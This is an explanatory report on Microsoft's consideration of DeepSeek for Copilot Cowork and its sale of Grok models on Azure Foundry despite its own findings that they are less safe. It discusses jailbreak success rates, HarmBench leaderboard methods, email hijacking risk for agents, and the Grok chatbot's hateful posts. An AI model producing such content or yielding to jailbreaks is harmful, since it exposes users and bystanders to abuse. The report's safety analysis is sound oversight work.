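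In June 2026 Microsoft considered putting a DeepSeek model into one of its own office products, Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out long tasks using a worker's emails, files and meetings. Cowork ran mainly on Anthropic's models, and heavy users were expensive to serve. Microsoft told Axios that it might offer a tuned copy of DeepSeek V4, or of another open model, as a cheaper option. Axios' *Microsoft weighs DeepSeek for Copilot Cowork* reports that the model would be optional and run entirely on Azure. Microsoft said it had already fine-tuned the model and added safeguards, including changes to reduce bias.

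Microsoft had taken this approach with MAI-DS-R1, but the risks were greater this time. A developer who chooses R1 on Foundry can read the model card and decide what the model may access, but an office worker is unlikely to do either. An agent that reads incoming email is also an obvious target for hijacking, which reducing bias doesn't protect against.

Most of the criticism was predicted but had not yet happened. Axios wrote that using a Chinese company's model could draw criticism, but quoted no critics. In *Microsoft DeepSeek*, Constantin (2026) expected the Trump administration to scrutinise the plan.

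On 16 June Microsoft announced Cowork 1, a cheaper model for the product, and said it would arrive "in the coming weeks". Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026) describes it as a secure, fine-tuned model and promises "removing model bias", without naming DeepSeek. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft’s Copilot Cowork Gets Model Choice Plus Usage-Based Billing*, called it a Microsoft-developed model. Cowork 1 was very probably the project Axios had described, since the price, timing and talk of bias all match. It's less certain that it was built on DeepSeek's model, because TestingCatalog's *Microsoft evaluates different open models for Cowork* reported, without naming its sources, that the team was considering other open models too.

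Microsoft also planned to use Cowork 1 in Cowork's automatic mode, which picks a model for each task. *(Co)work in Progress* (ilyagrebnov, 2026), the product's release log, which a Microsoft employee posts, lists the model for "everyday tasks". A worker who left the automatic mode on could therefore have used Cowork 1 without choosing it, even though it was described as "optional".

Cowork 1 seems to have missed its schedule. The log still listed it as "coming soon" on 24 August, ten weeks after the announcement. In November, Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026) listed new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Spataro (2026) wrote the same day in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* that employees could manually select models from those two companies. Microsoft may have delayed or dropped the DeepSeek plan. It also had less need for a Chinese model by then, because it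 was selling cheap models of its own.

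## Why did Microsoft sell Grok after finding it less safe than other models?

Microsoft doesn't appear to have answered this question directly. Its launch posts and model cards suggest its reasoning was that customers should be free to choose, Microsoft tells them what its tests found, and Azure's safeguards reduce the risk. That is reasonable for some customers, but Microsoft has not consistently told them what it found.

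### The launch of Grok 3

Microsoft added Grok 3 and the smaller Grok 3 mini to Foundry on 19 May 2025, the first day of its Build conference. Nadella, who had reportedly pushed for the deal, presented it through a recorded conversation with Musk. Musk was suing Microsoft at the time, having added it to a lawsuit against OpenAI the year before, alleging that the two had formed a de facto AI monopoly, according to GeekWire (2025).

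Days earlier, Grok had repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, unprompted, in conversations on Musk's social network, X. xAI blamed an employee's "unauthorized modification" (O'Brien, 2025, *Elon Musk is suing Microsoft*). Musk didn't mention the episode to Nadella, but said xAI would make mistakes and aimed to correct them quickly.

If xAI's explanation was right, the fault lay in how it ran its chatbot, not necessarily in the model. A company using Grok 3 on Azure would write its own instructions for the model and might never see that behaviour. But the company would still depend on xAI, which had let one employee change its chatbot's responses to the public.

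Microsoft hosted Grok 3 itself and billed customers directly, so the model was in the class that Microsoft evaluates. The main reason Sambasivam (2025) gave for adding it, in the launch post *Announcing Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini on Azure AI Foundry*, was that Microsoft wanted "an open, diverse AI ecosystem" and didn't want to rely on a single model provider. Sambasivam, a head of product for Azure's AI ecosystem, suggested using Grok 3 for financial forecasting, legal analysis and support with medical diagnosis.

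Microsoft also promised the same service-level agreements as for its other products, according to *xAI's Grok 3 comes to Microsoft Azure* (Wiggers, 2025). On safety, Sambasivam pointed to Azure's content filter and monitoring tools. Customers could "dial the safety settings up or down", from "maximum openness for research" to strict limits for a public-facing app. Sambasivam didn't mention any safety tests of Grok 3, whereas Sharma had at least said, when Microsoft launched R1, that the model had been through red teaming.

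### Why Microsoft delayed Grok 4

Musk released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, days after the Grok chatbot had praised Hitler on X. PolitiFact noted that before those posts, xAI had changed Grok's instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

Warren (2025) reported for The Verge, in *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*, that the posts caused alarm inside Microsoft just as it was preparing to launch Grok 4 on Foundry. Microsoft's testers attacked the model throughout July, and one source described some of the early reports as "very ugly". The company then worked on a private preview for a handful of customers. It refused to give Warren a statement attributable to a named spokesperson.

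Warren relied on unnamed sources, and "very ugly" is one person's description of early results. But the timing supports the account. Microsoft opened Grok 4 to all customers on 29 September, almost twelve weeks after Musk released it, whereas R1 had taken little more than a week. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials* also says a private preview came first.

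Microsoft was less cautious with other Grok models. xAI didn't switch its chatbot from Grok 3 to Grok 4 until 9 July, so the pro-Hitler posts came from a chatbot running on Grok 3, which Microsoft was already selling. Warren reported no change to those sales. By the time Grok 4 became available to everyone, Microsoft was also selling two versions of Grok 4 Fast and a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1.

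This is defensible, because if xAI's instructions caused the posts, Microsoft had little reason to withdraw the underlying model. But in that case the posts were also a weak reason to hold back Grok 4, and the red-team results were a much better one.

### What Microsoft told Grok 4's customers

Microsoft said in its launch post, *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry* (2025), that it had put the model through "a suite of safety tests and compliance checks" and that the content filter was on by default. It called Grok 4 "not a deploy and forget model" and advised customers to add their own checks and monitor the answers. Microsoft didn't give the test results in the post, but it twice referred readers to the model card.

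Microsoft wrote in its model card, *Grok 4* (2025), that it had found Grok 4 "less aligned" than other models it had evaluated and sold directly, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests. It added that Grok 4 might be more likely than other models to produce explicit content.

Microsoft gave nearly the same warning about R1. It sells both models directly, and they can't each be less aligned than all the others, so the phrase probably means something like "worse than most".

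As with R1, someone who read only the launch post could easily assume that the model had done well on Microsoft's tests.

### How the warnings changed in 2026

*Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) reported that Grok faced a backlash from governments around the world in January 2026 over sexualised images of women and children. xAI soon stopped users from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, according to *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). Microsoft appears to have made no public statement. Its model cards for Grok 4 and later Grok models list only text as output, so customers couldn't have made such images with those models.

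On 27 February Microsoft made Grok 4 generally available and launched Grok 4.1 Fast, this time with a warning in the announcement itself. Moneypenny (2026), in *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives*, wrote that 4.1 Fast might pose more risk than other models on Azure, including a greater chance of explicit or harmful content. Moneypenny gave no such warning about Grok 4 and said businesses now had a "production-ready path" to deploy it at scale.

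Microsoft also gave Grok 4.1 a safety prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives along with the user's message. Customers can't switch it off. The prompt should help with ordinary requests, but it works only if the model follows it, and jailbreaks are designed to stop models from following such instructions.

The next announcement, *Grok 4.20 is now available in Microsoft Foundry* (Moneypenny, 2026), described features that could improve reliability in "high-stakes applications" but omitted the warning and Microsoft's safety findings. The card, Microsoft's *Grok 4.2 Reasoning* (2026), does include a warning, but it names Grok 4.1. Someone probably copied it from the earlier card, so it's unclear whether Microsoft had tested the new model or given it the fixed safety prompt. The card's "Safety evaluations" section contains only a favourable summary that refers readers to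 xAI's publications.

Microsoft was much blunter about Grok 4.3. Microsoft's *grok-4.3* puts the finding under "Safety evaluations" and replaces "less aligned" with "less safe". Microsoft lists hateful, sexual and violent content, the glorification of self-harm, and successful jailbreaks as higher risks. It requires customers to use both its content filter and safety instructions, but says these "will probably not mitigate all the risks".

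| Model | Microsoft's finding on the card | Filter and safety instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (September 2025) | "Less aligned" than other direct models | Customers "should" use both |
| Grok 4.20 (May 2026 version of card) | "Less aligned", but the text names Grok 4.1 | Customers "should" use both |
| Grok 4.3 (2026) | "Less safe" than other direct models | Customers must use both |
| Grok 4.6 (August 2026) | None given | No requirement given |

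Microsoft's admission about Grok 4.3 seems to be more than routine legal caution. No safeguard removes every risk, but Microsoft also reports "significantly higher" jailbreak success rates for the model.

The new requirement's effectiveness depends on how well Microsoft enforces it. Microsoft can enforce the filter fairly easily, because customers need its approval to switch off the harm categories. But customers write their own safety instructions, and Microsoft doesn't explain on the card how it would check them.

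*Grok 4.6 Илона Маска добрался до Microsoft Foundry* (Jin, 2026) reported on 28 August that Grok 4.6 had reached Foundry. Microsoft's model card, *grok-4.6*, describes the model's abilities and lists unsuitable uses, but gives no result from Microsoft's safety evaluation. The launch post, reproduced in Argon Systems' *Grok 4.6 comes to Microsoft Foundry Models*, has no safety warning. Perhaps the model improved, or Microsoft hadn't finished testing it. If Microsoft had found it much safer than Grok 4.3, the company would have had good reason to say so.

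### How Microsoft ranks models by safety

Customers can also compare models on Foundry's safety leaderboard. Sarah Bird, Microsoft's head of Responsible AI, announced it in June 2025, a month after Grok 3 arrived, according to a Financial Times report cited by Verdict. The leaderboard ranks models by attack success rate on HarmBench, the collection of harmful requests that Microsoft also used to test MAI-DS-R1. Liu (2025) explained in *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* that a chart plots safety against quality, so a customer can look for the best model that meets a chosen safety level.

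Microsoft runs this test with its filters off and sends the harmful requests without any jailbreak. The ranking therefore measures how often a model complies when someone simply asks, not how well it resists a determined attacker or how many harmful answers would get past Azure's filter. The score also counts copyright violations.

On the Grok 4.3 card, Microsoft says the chart illustrates the model's higher "jailbreak success rates", but according to its own documentation, the chart's data involve no jailbreaks. Microsoft may have used different data for Grok, or used "jailbreak" loosely to mean any harmful request that succeeds. In the second case, the finding is arguably more worrying, because getting a harmful answer would take no skill.

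Microsoft puts the rates in a separate benchmark tab and in the chart, but not in the text of the card. A customer who reads only the text can't tell whether "significantly higher" means twice as high or ten times as high.

Liu acknowledged that HarmBench covers a limited set of topics and that no single public test can capture a model's safety. The leaderboard is still useful for a first comparison, but customers can't use it to determine whether Grok is safe enough for a particular application.

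### The case for selling with a warning

Microsoft has argued that customers benefit from choice, that it publishes what it finds, and that safeguards and a code of conduct limit the harm. These arguments all support selling Grok, although Microsoft hasn't combined them into one defence. It could also argue that customers could get Grok elsewhere anyway, but it doesn't appear to have done so.

**Customers can choose for themselves.** This works well when the customer bears the risk. A novelist's writing tool and a children's homework helper need different limits, and a developer is better placed than Microsoft to know which one they are building. But some of the risk falls on people who didn't choose Grok, including the developer's users and people who never use the product, such as someone whom a user harasses with its help.

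Microsoft has recognised part of this problem in its office software, where it has set sensible limits on Grok for people who will never see a model card. In September 2026 it began offering Grok in Copilot for Word, Excel and PowerPoint, but only to customers in its early-access programme, and with the models off by default (Shintaku, 2026, *Microsoft 365 Copilot adds SpaceXAI Grok models for Word, Excel, PowerPoint*). It excluded the EU, the UK and the European Free Trade Association countries from the preview (Quickenden, 2026, *Grok Models coming to M365 Copilot*). It also used system prompts to keep Grok professional (Windows Central, *Grok is officially inside Microsoft Word and Excel*).

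**Microsoft publishes its findings.** It deserves some credit for this, since few companies tell customers that a product they sell is less safe than the others. But Microsoft has sometimes made its warnings harder to find than necessary. Customers who relied on the announcements would have learned about the risk of Grok 4.1 Fast but not of Grok 4.20. Microsoft could include the finding and the main test scores in every launch post at almost no expense, though it might lose some sales.

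**Azure's safeguards limit the harm.** The filter targets much of the problem with Grok 4.3, because the four kinds of content it checks are the ones Microsoft found to be riskier. Windows Report's *Microsoft Adds Grok 4.3 to Foundry for Enterprise AI Workflows* says that deployments also include jailbreak detection.

Microsoft says its default guardrails don't target cybersecurity, biosecurity or chemical security. The filter may therefore let through dangerous technical help from Grok, such as an explanation of how to break into a network, if the answer contains nothing violent or hateful. The code of conduct forbids misuse, but it is a contract with the customer and won't stop an anonymous user of the customer's chatbot who wants to cause harm.

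**Customers could get Grok elsewhere.** This is partly true, since xAI sells access to its models directly. A company that would use Grok anyway may be better off using it behind Azure's filter, although xAI has its own safeguards. But Azure also brings Grok new customers, some of whom would otherwise have picked a safer model. Warren wrote that the deal mattered to xAI because it gave the company direct access to Microsoft's business customers.

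Which effect is larger depends on what Grok's Azure customers would otherwise have used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Grok gives 10 harmful answers per thousand when a company gets it from xAI and 4 behind Azure's filter, while a safer model behind the same filter gives 1. A company that uses Grok on Azure instead of getting it from xAI then receives 6 fewer harmful answers per thousand, and a company that uses it instead of the safer model receives 3 more. If all the companies use their models equally, selling Grok on Azure reduces harm if more than a third of its customers there would otherwise have gone to xAI. Microsoft may have some idea of the real share, but it hasn't published a figure.

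Together, these arguments make a decent case for selling Grok to developers who know about the findings, keep the filter on and test their own applications. The case is much weaker when the application gives the public technical advice, or when the customer has seen only a launch post.

### No published limit

Microsoft's findings about Grok all compare it with other models, and some model in a catalogue will always be the least safe. Ranking last doesn't justify removing a model that is still safe enough. To decide whether a model is safe enough, Microsoft needs an absolute limit, such as a maximum jailbreak rate with the filter on. It doesn't appear to have published one for other companies' models.

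Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a review system meant to reduce risks "to an acceptable level", with nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026. All the report's case studies of models cover Microsoft's own, including its image generators and MAI-Thinking-1, so they don't show how the company decides whether to sell a model like Grok.

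Elsewhere at Microsoft, the team behind Ask Microsoft, an assistant that answers customers' questions on the company's websites, runs automated safety tests and halts deployment if the assistant doesn't meet their quality standards. On Foundry, customers instead get a safety chart and decide for themselves how much risk is too much.

Microsoft probably had some internal standard for Grok 4, because it held the model back for weeks after the early red-team reports. Its launch post says the company worked with xAI over the final month to "enhance responsible design", but Microsoft has published no comparison of the model before and after that work. Grok 4 may have improved enough to meet the standard, or Microsoft may have decided that the filter and a warning were enough.
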